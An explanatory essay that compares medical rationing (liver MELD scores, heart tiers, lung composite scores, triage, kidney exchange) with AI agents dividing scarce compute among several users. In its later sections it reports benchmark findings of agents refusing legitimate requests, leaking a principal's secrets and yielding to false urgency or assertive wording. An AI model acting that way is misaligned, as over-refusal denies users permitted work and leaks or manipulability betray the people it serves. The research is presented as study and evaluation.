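# What organ allocation, triage and medicine rationing teach about AI agents serving competing users

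## Medical rationing and AI agents with several principals

*Resource Allocation*, a University of Washington teaching text by Jonsen and Edwards, defines medical rationing as distributing a scarce treatment to the people who need it, under rules for a fair distribution. Hospitals and transplant networks have done this for decades with organs, intensive-care beds, ventilators and drugs. A milder version of the problem now arises with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks such as writing code, running analyses or arranging meetings. One agent may work for several people at once, and their requests can conflict or add up to more than it can supply.

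Suppose a donated liver becomes available and two adults could use it. Both have the donor's blood type, and their hospitals are about equally far from the donor's. One fell ill recently and scores 35 on MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), a scale from 6 to 40 that uses blood tests to estimate how urgently someone needs a transplant. The other scores 24 and has waited two years. The US matching computer ranks the patient with the score of 35 first, despite the other's longer wait. Waiting time only breaks ties between patients with the same score in the same area, according to *Questions and Answers About Liver Allocation* from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees US transplantation.

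Suppose an AI agent runs jobs on a company's computers, and the team has eight hours of compute left before a deadline the next morning. One team member needs six hours to rerun an analysis for a client, and another needs five to test a software fix. Both tell the agent that their job is urgent. Nobody has written down how to choose between them, but the agent will still make a choice, even if it just starts whichever request came first.

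### Who asks, who speaks for them and who chooses

A principal is a person or organisation that an agent acts for and whose instructions it treats as authoritative. Askell and Carlsmith use the word in this sense in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They name three types of principal: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on Claude, and users. Claude still gives weight to other people's interests, but it does not take instructions from them.

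A claimant is anyone who asks for a share of a scarce resource. An advocate acts for one claimant, and an allocator chooses between claimants.

In the liver case, both patients are claimants, and each patient's transplant team is an advocate. The team accepts or declines an offer on its patient's behalf, according to *Organ allocation* (2025), a step-by-step account by LifeSource, an organisation that recovers donated organs. The American Medical Association holds that a doctor's primary ethical obligation is to promote the well-being of their patients. The allocator is the national transplant network, which ranks patients by its published policy. Patients can't give the network orders, so they are not its principals.

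The two colleagues are in a different position because they are principals of the same agent as well as claimants. Each expects the agent to follow their instructions and act in their interest, but it has to choose between them.

### Two kinds of conflict

In a conflict of instructions, two users want incompatible actions. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chief executive who tells a shared agent to halt work on a new model while an engineer tells it to continue. Extra computers would not help, because the work either stops or continues. In a conflict over quantity, the agent could satisfy both users if it had more of a scarce resource. The colleagues with the deadline have this kind of conflict, and so do the liver patients.

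The rules AI developers have published for handling conflicting instructions rest mainly on rank. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that covers instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude to lean towards the operator when operator and user truly disagree, unless that would mean, for example, actively harming the user or keeping the user from urgent help. Rank does little to resolve conflicts over how much of an agent's time each person gets. Two colleagues in the same role have the same rank, and where ranks differ, a manager's trivial job would take every hour that a junior colleague badly needs.

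Yang and colleagues express the general problem as a formula. Each user *i* gets some value U*ᵢ*(*a*) from an action *a* and has a priority weight *wᵢ*. The agent should pick the permitted action with the largest weighted sum, *w*₁U₁(*a*) + *w*₂U₂(*a*) + … . An action is not permitted if it reveals private information to the wrong person, or if it favors a lower-ranking user over a conflicting request from a higher-ranking one.

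If a finished job is worth 1 to its owner, an unfinished job is worth 0, and both colleagues have equal weight, the formula gives an even split of the eight hours of compute a score of 0, because four hours each finishes neither job. Running either job to the end scores 1. The formula therefore rules out the even split but leaves a tie between the two colleagues. Even the slightest difference in weights would decide whose job runs, and the weights have to come from outside the formula.

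Yang and colleagues fixed the weights in advance for their tests and left the harder case, where weights differ or change with the task, to future work. Their benchmark, Muses-Bench, mostly tests how models handle conflicting instructions. *Org-Agent* (2026), a paper on agents that serve whole organisations, counts 304 scenarios in the benchmark in which an agent decides which of 2 to 20 users' instructions to accept, and 108 in which it finds a meeting time for up to ten people. The meeting task comes closest to allocating something scarce. Yang and colleagues also warn that a model without an explicit rule may favour whoever words a request most assertively.

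Usage quotas, tools and people's time can run short, as well as compute. Many teams share a usage quota, a cap on how much work a model will do for the account in a day or a month, and one person's long job can use it up. A database may accept only so many queries a minute, and a test machine may run only one program at a time. If a director has one free hour on Thursday, an agent that keeps the director's calendar can give it to only one person. When an agent needs human approval to make a payment or change important code, the reviewer's time becomes the bottleneck. That shortage is probably the hardest to relieve, because training a reviewer takes much longer than renting more computers, which a company can do in minutes.

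Doctors face a version of this last shortage. Jonsen and Edwards observe that all physicians ration their own time, mostly by common sense, for instance by taking on only as many patients as they can treat competently. They add that such rules of thumb are not enough for rationing intensive-care beds.

### Organs, emergency care and drugs

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) keeps the US organ waiting list and sets allocation policies, under HRSA's oversight. One contractor ran the whole network for more than 35 years. According to HRSA's *Modernizing the Nation’s Organ Donation, Procurement, and Transplantation System*, the agency has since given the network an independent board and divided the work among several vendors, with the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) still running the matching system. Transplant centres, the hospitals that perform the operations,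 decide whom to accept as candidates and enter their medical data. Organ procurement organisations, each with its own region, recover the organs and enter the donor's data. The matching system then screens out incompatible patients and ranks the rest. UNOS's *How we match organs* calls the resulting list a match run, and it can hold thousands of names for one donor. The procurement organisation offers the organ to the highest-ranked patient's transplant team, which must decide quickly. If the team refuses, the offer moves down the list. About 100,000 people are waiting at any time, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026), and US surgeons performed just over 49,000 transplants in 2025.

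Hospital triage works without a waiting list. Staff choose among patients who all need attention at once, and the rule depends on how bad the shortage is. In a crowded emergency department, Jonsen and Edwards explain, staff first treat people who will get worse without immediate care, and stable patients wait. In a disaster or a war, the order can flip. Doctors first treat people they can help quickly and successfully, especially soldiers or firefighters who can go back to work. They may leave the most badly injured until last, even at risk of death, if treating them would take too much time from the rescue. Jonsen and Edwards accept the disaster rule only because the public welfare plainly requires it. For longer emergencies, such as a pandemic that leaves too few ventilators, health authorities write official rules called crisis standards of care.

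Who rations a scarce drug depends on the drug. In the 1940s an expert committee gave the new drug penicillin to American soldiers before civilians (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009, *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*). The committee considered how well the drug would work and how soon the patient would return to duty, and it did not consult the public. For pandemic influenza, federal advisers drew up vaccine priorities that favoured people whose work protects others, such as those who make the vaccine. Health systems also ration less visibly, by deciding what to pay for. Britain's National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence has used quality-adjusted life-years, which multiply years of life by a rating of their quality. If moderately impaired mobility is rated 0.85, ten years in that state count the same as eight and a half in perfect health. Unlike a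 transplant network, which chooses between individuals, a payer or vaccine planner mostly chooses between groups of people.

### The principles and where they part

Persad and colleagues examined eight principles for rationing medical care. Two treat people equally, two favour the worst off, two aim to produce the most benefit, and two promote or reward usefulness to others.

| Principle | Who goes first | Main objection | Verdict of Persad and colleagues |
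|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery (equal chance) | Whoever wins the draw | Ignores every difference between people | Include |
| First come, first served (waiting time) | Whoever joined the queue earliest | Favours wealthy and well-connected people | Exclude |
| Sickest first | Whoever will fare worst without treatment | Ignores how much treatment will help, and who will be as sick later | Exclude |
| Youngest first | Whoever has had the fewest years of life | Puts infants ahead of young adults | Include |
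| Most lives saved | The larger number of people | Ignores how long each has lived or will live | Include |
| Most life-years saved | Whoever will gain the most years | Ignores how many years each person has already had | Include |
| Future usefulness | People who will help save others | Invites abuse in the choice of occupations | Only in some public health emergencies |
| Reward for past service | People who made a sacrifice, such as organ donors | Needs intrusive inquiries | Only for irreplaceable people with serious losses |

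The principles conflict in an example from Persad and colleagues. A hospital can save either one 20-year-old, who would live another 60 years, or three 70-year-olds, who would live another ten years each. Saving the most lives favours the three 70-year-olds, while saving the most years of life favours the 20-year-old, by 60 to 30, as does putting the youngest first. A lottery is ambiguous, because a coin toss between the two options gives the 20-year-old a one in two chance, while a draw among all four people gives one in four. Persad and colleagues call the right answer unclear. The same problem arises whenever a compute scheduler could finish either one long, valuable job or three short ones.

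Their verdicts depend on a distinction between insufficient and flawed principles. An insufficient principle leaves out something that matters but can still be part of a larger system. A flawed principle gives weight to something that should not count, such as the money and free time that help people reach a queue early. They judge sickest first to be flawed as well, and their argument applies to the two liver patients. The patient who scores 24 today may have a progressive disease and score 35 next year. Treating the sicker patient now makes sense if another liver will arrive in time for the patient who scores 24. In a lasting shortage, though, giving that patient a liver next year means someone else goes without.

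Many people in medicine still favor putting urgent cases first. US liver policy ranks patients mainly by urgency, and the AMA gives first priority to patients whom treatment will save from premature death or extremely poor outcomes. Urgency looks easier to defend for AI agents than for livers, because the objection to it depends on a lasting shortage. A quota that resets at midnight creates only a temporary shortage, so the agent can run the job due tonight first and the other job tomorrow.

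There is more agreement that social worth should not decide who gets treated. In 1962 a committee in Seattle had too few dialysis machines for the patients who would benefit, and began to weigh what each patient might contribute to society. Jonsen and Edwards say the results were highly discriminatory and favored educated and religious people. They report that many bioethicists would have chosen a lottery or even first come, first served. The AMA also rules out any use of social worth in these decisions.

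Persad and colleagues conclude that no single principle is enough and that "medical need" cannot replace principles, since deciding which medical facts should count is already a value judgement. They combine several principles in the complete lives system, which gives people aged roughly 15 to 40 the best chance of treatment. They answer the charge that this discriminates against older people by replying that everyone who is 65 now was once 25. Transplant networks combine principles using points, and increasingly using a composite score, which adds up several weighted aims into a single number.

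### Why medicine is worth studying

Research on AI agents with several principals has barely begun. Yang and colleagues describe their April 2026 study, which used simulated users, as the first systematic one. Medicine is an imperfect substitute for such research, since a late analysis is not fatal and a company can buy more compute. But it offers decades of real decisions, with long written records for organ allocation in particular.

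The rules are written precisely enough for a computer to apply, so the patient who scores 24 can find out why someone else came first and argue that the rule is wrong. There are also records of what happens under the rules. According to HRSA, federal law requires the OPTN to collect, analyse and publish data, and a public registry lets anyone compare transplant centres. Syed Ali Husain, a kidney specialist at NYU Langone Health, told the Associated Press of a large study that found about a 16-fold difference between centres in how quickly a patient gets a kidney. A patient who sees only one hospital can't notice that difference.

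The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has also investigated the failures. Its report *Systemic Issues Plague Life-Saving Organ Transplant Program* (2026) says that 19% of organ allocations in 2024 went out of sequence, skipping patients who should have had an offer. It also describes a complaint about the procurement organisation serving Kentucky. The OPTN closed the case without corrective action, but a later federal investigation found a pattern of risk to patients. According to HRSA's *August 2026 update* (2026), the government moved to decertify Network for Hope, which serves the state, after a year of oversight had failed to correct the problems.

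## Separating the advocate from the allocator

A doctor who treats a patient is that patient's advocate. If the same doctor also decides who gets the last intensive-care bed, they must weigh their own patient against strangers. Ethicists call this dual agency, and Marcia Angell, a physician who opposed it, called doctors in this position double agents.

The American Medical Association (AMA, 2011) once told doctors to leave allocation decisions about their own patients to others, so that they could go on acting as advocates. It has since dropped that instruction and now asks doctors to help write fair allocation policies. In a companion opinion, *Physician Stewardship of Health Care Resources* (2022), the AMA calls careful management of shared resources compatible with loyalty to the individual patient. It says that when two treatments offer a similar balance of benefit and harm, the doctor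 should choose the one that uses fewer resources. That case is easy because the patient gives up almost nothing, but people disagree about what a doctor should do when the treatment that uses fewer resources is also worse.

### The argument for undivided loyalty

Norman Levinsky, who chaired medicine at Boston University, argued in 1984 that doctors must do whatever they believe may help each patient, regardless of cost. Ubel (2002), in *Physicians, Thou Shalt Ration*, explains the reasoning behind this view and rejects it. Ubel's example is a patient with acid reflux whose doctor knows that omeprazole would work better but prescribes the cheaper cimetidine. Ubel calls this bedside rationing because the doctor chooses to give the patient less than the best care in order to save society's resources. If the health plan had required cimetidine first, the plan would have done the rationing.

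The argument against bedside rationing starts from patients' dependence on their doctors. Patients know less, are often frightened, and can't legally prescribe for themselves. Because the stakes are also high, doctors are fiduciaries, which means they must act for people who can't easily protect their own interests. A car mechanic also knows more than the customer, but owes the customer little beyond honesty. Ubel replies that no doctor pursues a patient's interests without limit. He guesses that even Levinsky did not order a thyroid test for every patient every few months. Ubel and a colleague, David Asch, also presented 1,000 American internists with a case in which a doctor saves society money by offering a cheaper, less effective test for colon cancer. Only 20% thought this was inappropriate. The survey is good evidence that doctors accept such trade-offs, but it didn't include patients.

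Opponents also argue that rationing by doctors damages trust. A patient who suspects the doctor of saving money may keep quiet about symptoms or risky behaviour, and will then get worse care. Ubel thinks doctors can ration without doing much damage to trust, but gives no evidence.

If a doctor withholds omeprazole and the insurer keeps the savings, no other patient gains. Hurst and Danis (2007) accept this in *A Framework for Rationing by Clinical Judgment* and argue that doctors should ration only inside a closed system, where a patient who gives something up could benefit when others do the same. One reply to Angell similarly conceded that insurers' profits must be fair, that doctors must tell patients when money is the reason for forgoing care, and that nobody should pay doctors directly for withholding it.

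Finally, a ban on bedside rationing works only if someone else can do the rationing, and this is the assumption Ubel attacks hardest. A health plan that limits omeprazole by rule needs exceptions for patients who tried the cheaper drug under another insurer, patients with certain stomach infections and severe cases, as well as staff to check them all. One institution where Ubel worked instead required a specialist's approval for each prescription. The specialists got so tired of the phone calls that they told their colleagues to write down that they had approval. Mantel, in *A Defense of Physicians' Gatekeeping*, also holds that the United States can't control health costs without bedside rationing, and proposes reforming malpractice law and informed consent to allow it. Pellegrino, in *Rationing Health Care*, considers this reasoning ethically perilous because it starts with a legitimate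 worry about costs and ends with financial pressure on doctors to give less care.

The two sides are partly arguing about different decisions. Hurst and Danis distinguish choosing which of two identified patients gets a bed from judging that an extra drug would do too little good to justify its price. Ubel's examples are nearly all of the second kind, and doctors make thousands of those decisions a day, far too many to send to a committee. The case for a separate allocator is much stronger when two known patients need the same bed and the doctor has a duty to only one of them.

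### Triage teams and transplant centres

Hospitals planning for a disaster usually give that choice to a triage officer or team, who do not treat the patients they rank. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the appointees were usually respected leaders in intensive care, palliative care or bioethics, according to *US Clinicians’ Experiences and Perspectives on Resource Limitation and Patient Care*.

Transplantation goes further, because the national matching system does all the ranking. A surgeon with two patients who could use the same liver doesn't have to choose between them. The surgeon only decides whether to accept the organ for the patient it was offered to, which an advocate can do with a clear conscience.

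There is little evidence on how well the separation works. *Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations* describes simulations in Washington State in which team members had the narrow task of allocating a scarce resource fairly across a population. They were still reluctant to stop thinking about what each patient needed, and the task could feel contrary to their professional values.

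A triage officer who has never met the patient has no loyalty to set aside, but also has less information to go on. *A retrospective cohort pilot study to evaluate a triage tool* tested a protocol from Ontario on the records of past patients. The triage officers knew much less about each patient than an intensive-care doctor normally would, and in 20.5% of cases they reported having too little data for a clear clinical picture. Two of the officers disagreed so often that many cases went to an arbitrator, who sided with the same officer 95.7% of the time. If one officer judges cases that differently from colleagues, a patient's chances depend on who is on duty.

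*Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice*, a Dutch simulation study, found that triage can distress team members, and recommended psychological support. None of these studies measured whether patients fare better or are treated more fairly when a triage team decides instead of their own doctors, so for now the case for triage teams depends on the argument about divided loyalty.

### Hospitals and regions that can hold back

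A central allocator can rank only the claims it receives, and hospitals sometimes withhold claims. Kidney exchange is the clearest example. Someone who wants to give a kidney to a relative may be incompatible with them. Two such patient-donor pairs can swap donors, and a larger pool of pairs makes more swaps possible.

Suppose City Hospital has two pairs that could swap with each other. County Hospital also has two pairs, and each can swap with a different one of City's pairs but with nobody else. If both hospitals register everyone, all four patients get kidneys. If City matches its own pairs first, its two patients get kidneys and County's two don't. Two of City's patients get kidneys either way, so City gains nothing by registering its pairs and may face some delay or risk.

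Hospitals do behave like this. *Indian Kidney Exchange Program* (2021) describes an incentive to match easy pairs in-house and register only the hard ones, which then pile up in the national pool. *Long-term causal effects of economic mechanisms on agent incentives* (2014) cites reports of hospitals manipulating exchanges. In its model, a hospital can't lie about whether two pairs are compatible, because that would be easy to uncover, but it can leave pairs off the list. *Low-Risk Mechanisms for the Kidney Exchange Game* (2015) argues, however, that a hospital will probably register all its pairs if it loses almost nothing by being honest.

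Countries face the same choice when they consider joining an international exchange. *The NTU Partitioned Matching Game for International Kidney Exchange Programs* (2024) assumes that each country wants the most transplants for its own patients and that countries cannot pay each other for losses. It seeks a design that makes joining worthwhile without reducing total transplants. Simulations it cites found significantly more transplants when countries cooperated fully than when they shared only their hard-to-match patients.

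The condition that such a design has to meet is called a participation constraint. Every member must do at least as well inside the pool as alone:

*u*ᵣ(pool) ≥ *u*ᵣ(alone), for every member *r*.

Suppose the North recovers ten kidneys a year for ten new patients, but two go to waste because nobody compatible is waiting nearby. The South recovers four kidneys for twenty new patients and uses them all. With a shared list, all fourteen kidneys go to patients.

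| Transplants per year | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lists | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Shared list, equal chance for all 30 patients | 4.7 | 9.3 | 14 |
| Shared list with some priority for the North | 9 | 5 | 14 |

Equal chances look fair and save the most patients, but the North loses more than three transplants a year and has good reason to leave. If it leaves, the total falls back to twelve. Giving the North some priority keeps all fourteen transplants and makes both regions better off than they were alone.

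Okada (2026) proves a general version of this in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*. In the model, patients and organs arrive at random, patients may drop out while they wait, and an organ is lost if no waiting patient is compatible. Some shared policy always makes every region better off, because it can reproduce what each region did alone and also use organs that would have been lost. But a policy that maximises total benefit can still leave a region worse off.

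In one of Okada's examples, the first region has five times as many organs as the second and a third as many patients. Patients in the second region who stand to benefit a lot outrank patients in the first who stand to benefit less, so organs go from the first region to the second. Okada proposes a lottery, held once for each patient at registration. It moves about 46% of the first region's lower-benefit patients above the second region's higher-benefit ones, which is just enough to return the first region to its old average.

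However, the average does not show the loss to lower-benefit patients in the first region. Okada's figures imply that their chance of a transplant fell from 26% to 17%, while that of higher-benefit patients rose from 40% to 45%. Protecting every group of patients as well as every region reduces the total benefit by 4.4%.

Okada also ran the model on American kidney data from 2023. One national list produced 2.58% more transplants than eleven separate regional lists, but four regions lost by joining. Adjusting the priorities kept the whole gain, and no region lost. The calibration is rough because it treats all kidneys as one type and assumes that any given kidney suits 20% of waiting patients. Okada uses it to illustrate how the constraint can bind, not to judge the current American system, which no longer uses fixed regions.

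Teams that share computers are in a similar position. Idle computing hours, like kidneys, can't be stored, so a shared agent can use hours that separate quotas would waste. But a team with a generous quota may refuse to join, or give the shared agent only its awkward jobs, if it would lose hours to busier teams. Guaranteeing each team its old share would remove that reason, but it wouldn't protect a junior member whose jobs now come last within the team, just as Okada's regional guarantee didn't protect the lower-benefit patients.

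### What AI developers and the law say about several principals

AI companies' rules partly settle who decides. OpenAI's chain of command ranks OpenAI above developers and developers above users. Askell and Carlsmith's constitution for Claude has a similar order, but also lets an operator tell Claude how to prioritise users and give them authority over different areas. For example, one user might be in charge of a project's design and another in charge of its resources. Claude should then follow each of them in their own area, as an employee would in a complex organisation.

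For the two colleagues who both want compute, that arrangement would make the person in charge of resources the allocator, and the agent would only carry out the decision. This seems better than having the agent choose, as long as someone holds that job and can be reached the night before a deadline. Otherwise the agent would still have to choose.

The law has long dealt with this problem, because a trustee often manages one fund for several people. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, apply the legal duties of loyalty and care to AI systems run by organisations that owe those duties to others. A trustee with several beneficiaries also has a duty of impartiality. The trustee must balance their interests without self-interest or favouritism, but need not treat them equally. Benthall and Shekman want designers to identify a system's principals before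 making any technical choices.

This duty of impartiality allows an agent to give six hours to one colleague and two hours to the other, but not because one of them is friendlier or because the company that built the agent earns more from that person's job. It doesn't determine which colleague should get the six hours.

### Can an agent stay loyal to one person?

If each user had an agent as an advocate, that agent would have to stay on its user's side under pressure. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests this with PrincipalBench, 75 simulated tasks in which an agent acts for one user while talking to someone with other interests. In one task, the agent is selling a used car for $15,000. The owner would accept $12,000 and has told the agent to keep that private. A buyer asks for the lowest acceptable price, then offers $11,500 and threatens to walk away. The agent can fail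 by revealing the minimum, by giving in, or by hinting that the owner is keen to sell. The benchmark also penalizes agents for refusing their own user's legitimate requests, such as a summary of the user's notes, because otherwise an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Li and Shi ran 13 models on a core set of 36 tasks, each under three sets of instructions. Nine models failed their principal in at most 19.5% of cases, three failed in 53.6% to 75.3%, and one fell in between. The worst group failed because they refused legitimate requests, in 67% of cases on average against 14% for the best group; they rarely leaked secrets. Adding loyalty rules to the instructions, or training small models to act as if they had been given those rules, reduced one kind of failure but increased the other. The models tested, including GPT-5, have since been superseded, and Li works for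 Pine AI, a company that sells agents of this kind. The trade-off plausibly applies to newer models too, because an agent that guards information more closely has more chances to refuse by mistake.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, built a larger benchmark of 10,298 examples, which covers manipulation as well as leaks. To measure leaks, a second model reads the conversation and tries to reconstruct the principal's secrets. Each secret *i* has a weight *wᵢ* from 1 to 3 for how damaging it is, and a score *sᵢ* from 0 to 1 for how much of it the second model recovers. Leakage is the weighted average:

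*L* = Σ *wᵢsᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*.

If a renter's agent reveals the renter's maximum budget (weight 3) but keeps the preferred moving date secret (weight 1), leakage, the weighted share of private details revealed, is 3/4. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, had 37% leakage. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, disclosed a renter's budget in a negotiation and changed its financial advice in response to made-up endorsements and false urgency. Huang and colleagues trained small models by rewarding useful answers and penalising leaks, which cut leakage in single replies by 31 to 44 percentage points. But the opponent in training was fixed, and real counterparties will try new tactics.

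### A personal agent for each user and a separate allocator

The medical arrangement suggests giving each user a personal AI agent and having a separate agent divide the shared resource. The colleague with the client analysis could tell their own agent in confidence that the client is about to leave. That agent would request six hours and explain the deadline. The allocating agent would see both colleagues' requests in the same form and owe neither colleague special loyalty.

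This works only if the advocates are about equally good. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal agents that bargain for their users, cites field pilots in which agents traded on behalf of employees. Model quality affected the prices people got, but they didn't notice. Someone with a weaker agent might keep losing compute without knowing why, much as a patient can't see that another hospital would have found them a kidney sooner. An employer could avoid this by giving everyone the same agent, but a public service that sells better agents to those who pay more would find it harder to claim that its allocation is fair.

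Personal agents would also have an incentive to overstate their users' needs, as doctors sometimes do for their patients. Like the Ontario triage officers, the allocator would have to decide with little information. It could ask for more, but each question takes time, and the answer may expose something the user wanted kept private.

Many of an agent's decisions are too small to pass to an allocator. Hurst and Danis describe an intensive-care team with 90 minutes for its morning round of ten patients. Many patients need more than their equal share of nine minutes, and those in the last beds often get barely adequate attention. An agent working through a queue of requests makes the same kind of choice whenever it decides to check an answer again. Ubel's argument about small decisions applies here. A sensible division would send the six-hour job to the allocator and leave the extra check to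 the agent, under a general guideline.

Hurst and Danis's condition of reciprocity matters for these small decisions too. Inside one company, when one colleague gives up an hour, another gets it and may return the favour next week. When a public AI service shortens a user's answer to save compute, the company running it may keep the saving, and the user then has the same complaint as the patient whose insurer kept the money.

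The most awkward objection is that the personal agents and the allocator may all be copies of the same model. None of the three loyalty benchmarks tests an allocator that divides a resource between users, so the evidence on this is indirect. Copies can have separate instructions and private information, which is much of what separation achieves in a hospital. Triage officers and treating doctors also go to the same medical schools, and the Washington teams still thought like treating doctors.

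If the advocate and the allocator were copies of one model, they would share faults more exactly than two doctors do. Li and Shi found that the tendency to over-refuse was associated with particular model releases. Yang and colleagues warn that a model may be swayed by assertive wording. If so, a personal agent built on that model might learn that assertive requests succeed, and an allocator built on it would reward them. Using different models for the two roles would help only if they didn't have the same weakness.

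Copying transplantation more closely may work better. The system that ranks liver patients applies a published formula to data that hospitals enter, so a surgeon's eloquence doesn't affect the calculation. Similarly, an AI allocator could be an ordinary program that compares deadlines, job lengths and past use, with only the advocates using language models. Shared bias could then enter through the data the agents report, but not through the ranking.

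## How organ systems turn conflicting claims into a ranking

A program that compares deadlines, job lengths and past use still needs a rule for combining them. The US transplant network uses three kinds of rule. It sorts heart candidates into tiers, ranks liver candidates by one score that predicts death, and ranks lung candidates by their total points across several aims.

### Hearts: tiers

A tier rule puts everyone in a higher group ahead of everyone in a lower one, at least among patients about equally far from the donor. Before October 2018, adults waiting for a heart were in one of three active tiers, called 1A, 1B and 2. Kittleson (2018), in *Recent advances in heart transplantation*, explains that three were too few. Patients on ECMO, a machine that pumps blood out of the body, adds oxygen and returns it, had the same 1A priority as closely monitored patients on a drip of heart-stimulating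 drugs, although the ECMO patients were more likely to die. Most candidates were in the top tier by then, according to Kim, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation following the 2018 adult heart allocation policy*, so a place in it gave little advantage.

The network replaced the three tiers with six statuses, mostly by splitting 1A.

| Status | Typical patients | Old tier |
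|---|---|---|
| 1 | On ECMO, or on pumps for both sides of the heart that keep them in hospital | Mostly 1A |
| 2 | On a balloon pump or another temporary pump, or with a life-threatening heart rhythm | Mostly 1A |
| 3 | On closely monitored heart drugs, or with an infected or clotted implanted pump | 1A |
| 4 | Stable with an implanted pump, or born with a heart defect | 1B, or no tier of their own |
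| 5 | Waiting for another organ as well | 2 |
| 6 | Everyone else who is ready for a transplant | 2 |

Kim and colleagues found that under the new rule, the median wait for patients on ECMO fell from 11 days to 5, and the share who survived a year after the transplant rose from 69% to 84%. The earlier group had only 50 patients, though, and doctors may have started putting less sick patients on ECMO. When a patient's tier depends on their treatment, doctors have a reason to choose the treatment that gives a higher tier. The share of heart recipients who came to transplant on ECMO rose from 1.2% to 6.1%, and the use of balloon pumps also grew.

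With only six tiers, two patients in status 2 count as equally urgent even if one is far closer to death. At the border between two tiers, a small medical difference can decide who ranks higher, because the healthiest patient in status 2 goes ahead of the sickest in status 3.

The chain of command that AI developers use for conflicting instructions is also a tier rule, since no number of users can outrank a developer. A team could also use tiers for compute by telling its agent to run every job marked "urgent" first. Most jobs would probably soon be marked urgent, just as most heart patients were once in tier 1A.

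### Livers: one predictive score

MELD avoids these borders by giving each liver patient a number. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic first developed it to predict survival after a procedure that relieves pressure in the liver's veins, and the transplant network adopted it in 2002. The original formula used three blood tests:

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

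Bilirubin is a waste product that a healthy liver removes, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine rises when the kidneys fail. The natural logarithm, ln, makes the score depend on ratios, so doubling bilirubin adds 2.6 points whether it rises from 1 to 2 or from 10 to 20. Doubling INR adds 7.8 points. Results below 1 count as 1, creatinine above 4 counts as 4, and the network rounds the total and caps it at 40.

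The network added blood sodium in 2016, because low sodium is a sign of advanced liver disease. The version now in use, MELD 3.0, dates from 2023:

MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 × ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 × (137 − sodium) − 0.24 × (137 − sodium) × ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 × ln(INR) + 11.14 × ln(creatinine) + 1.85 × (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 × (3.5 − albumin) × ln(creatinine) + 6

The liver makes the protein albumin, so a low level is a bad sign. The formula limits sodium to between 125 and 137 and albumin to between 1.5 and 3.5, and it caps creatinine at 3 instead of 4. Women get 1.33 extra points because creatinine comes from muscle and women have less muscle on average, so a woman's kidneys are usually in worse condition than those of a man with the same creatinine level. The old formula therefore underestimated many women's risk, even though it didn't use sex as an input.

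These changes can reverse the order of two patients. Suppose a woman has a bilirubin of 4, an INR of 2, a creatinine of 1.5, a sodium of 130 and an albumin of 2.5. A man has a bilirubin of 6 and the same INR and creatinine, but his sodium is 137 and his albumin 3.5. He ranks first under the original formula, 25 to 23, but she ranks first under MELD 3.0, 29 to 25. Her low sodium adds 3.4 points, her sex 1.3 and her low albumin 1.1.

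Ranking patients by a single predictive score leaves out whatever the score doesn't predict. MELD estimates the risk of dying within about three months without a transplant, so two patients who score 30 rank equally even if one would probably live twenty years with the new liver and the other five. MELD also doesn't reflect dangers that don't show up in the blood tests it uses, such as a growing tumour, and the network handles these through exceptions. The score works only if hospitals report the test results honestly.

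### Lungs: a weighted sum

Until 2023, the lung system sorted candidates into 36 classes for each donor before it compared their medical scores. Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, give an example of the result. A candidate 249 nautical miles from the donor, with an identical blood type, always came before one at 251 miles whose blood type was merely compatible, even if the second was much sicker. The network replaced the classes with a composite score out of 100. Each component has a weight, which is the most points it can add. Each candidate gets a rating between 0 and 1 on each component, and the score is the sum of the weights multiplied by the ratings:

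Score = *W*₁*R*₁ + *W*₂*R*₂ + … + *W*₈*R*₈

OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating the Lung Composite Allocation Score* sets out the current weights, which took effect in May 2026.

| Component | Weight before | Weight now | What earns points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 25 | 23.61 | Fewer expected days of life in the next year without a transplant |
| Survival afterwards | 25 | 23.61 | More expected days of life in the five years after a transplant |
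| Blood type | 5 | 4.72 | A type that few donors suit: full points for O, none for AB |
| Antibodies | 5 | 4.72 | An immune system that would attack most donors' lungs |
| Height | 5 | 4.72 | A chest that most donors' lungs would not fit |
| Age | 20 | 18.89 | Joining the list before turning 18 |
| Past donation | 5 | 4.72 | Having given an organ while alive |
| Distance | 10 | 15 | A transplant hospital close to the donor's hospital |

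The survival rating is a straight line, so each extra expected day after the transplant adds the same amount. The urgency rating is a curve. If *d* is the number of days a candidate would probably live in the next year without a transplant, the rating is:

*R* = (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1) / 24

Someone who would live the whole year gets 0, and someone about to die gets nearly 1. The 25 in the formula makes a lost day worth 25 times as much at the most urgent end of the curve as at the least urgent end, about 0.22 points against 0.009. Miller and Alcorn explain this choice by how long each person can wait for another offer. One lost day takes away a quarter of the remaining chance of an offer for someone with four days left, but only a hundredth for someone with 100 days left. They write that a straight line would be right if urgency points were meant to measure total life saved, because every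 day of life would count the same. The committee that designed the score gave these points for fairness instead, so its choice of curve was an ethical decision.

Suppose two adults are the same on everything except urgency and distance. Ana would probably live 10 days without a transplant, and her hospital is 600 nautical miles from the donor. Ben would probably live 60 days, and his hospital is 40 miles away. The other six components add the same amount to both scores, so the table leaves them out.

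| Rule | Ana: urgency + distance | Ben: urgency + distance | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rule | 21.54 + 9.75 = 31.29 | 13.51 + 14.76 = 28.27 | Ana by 3.02 |
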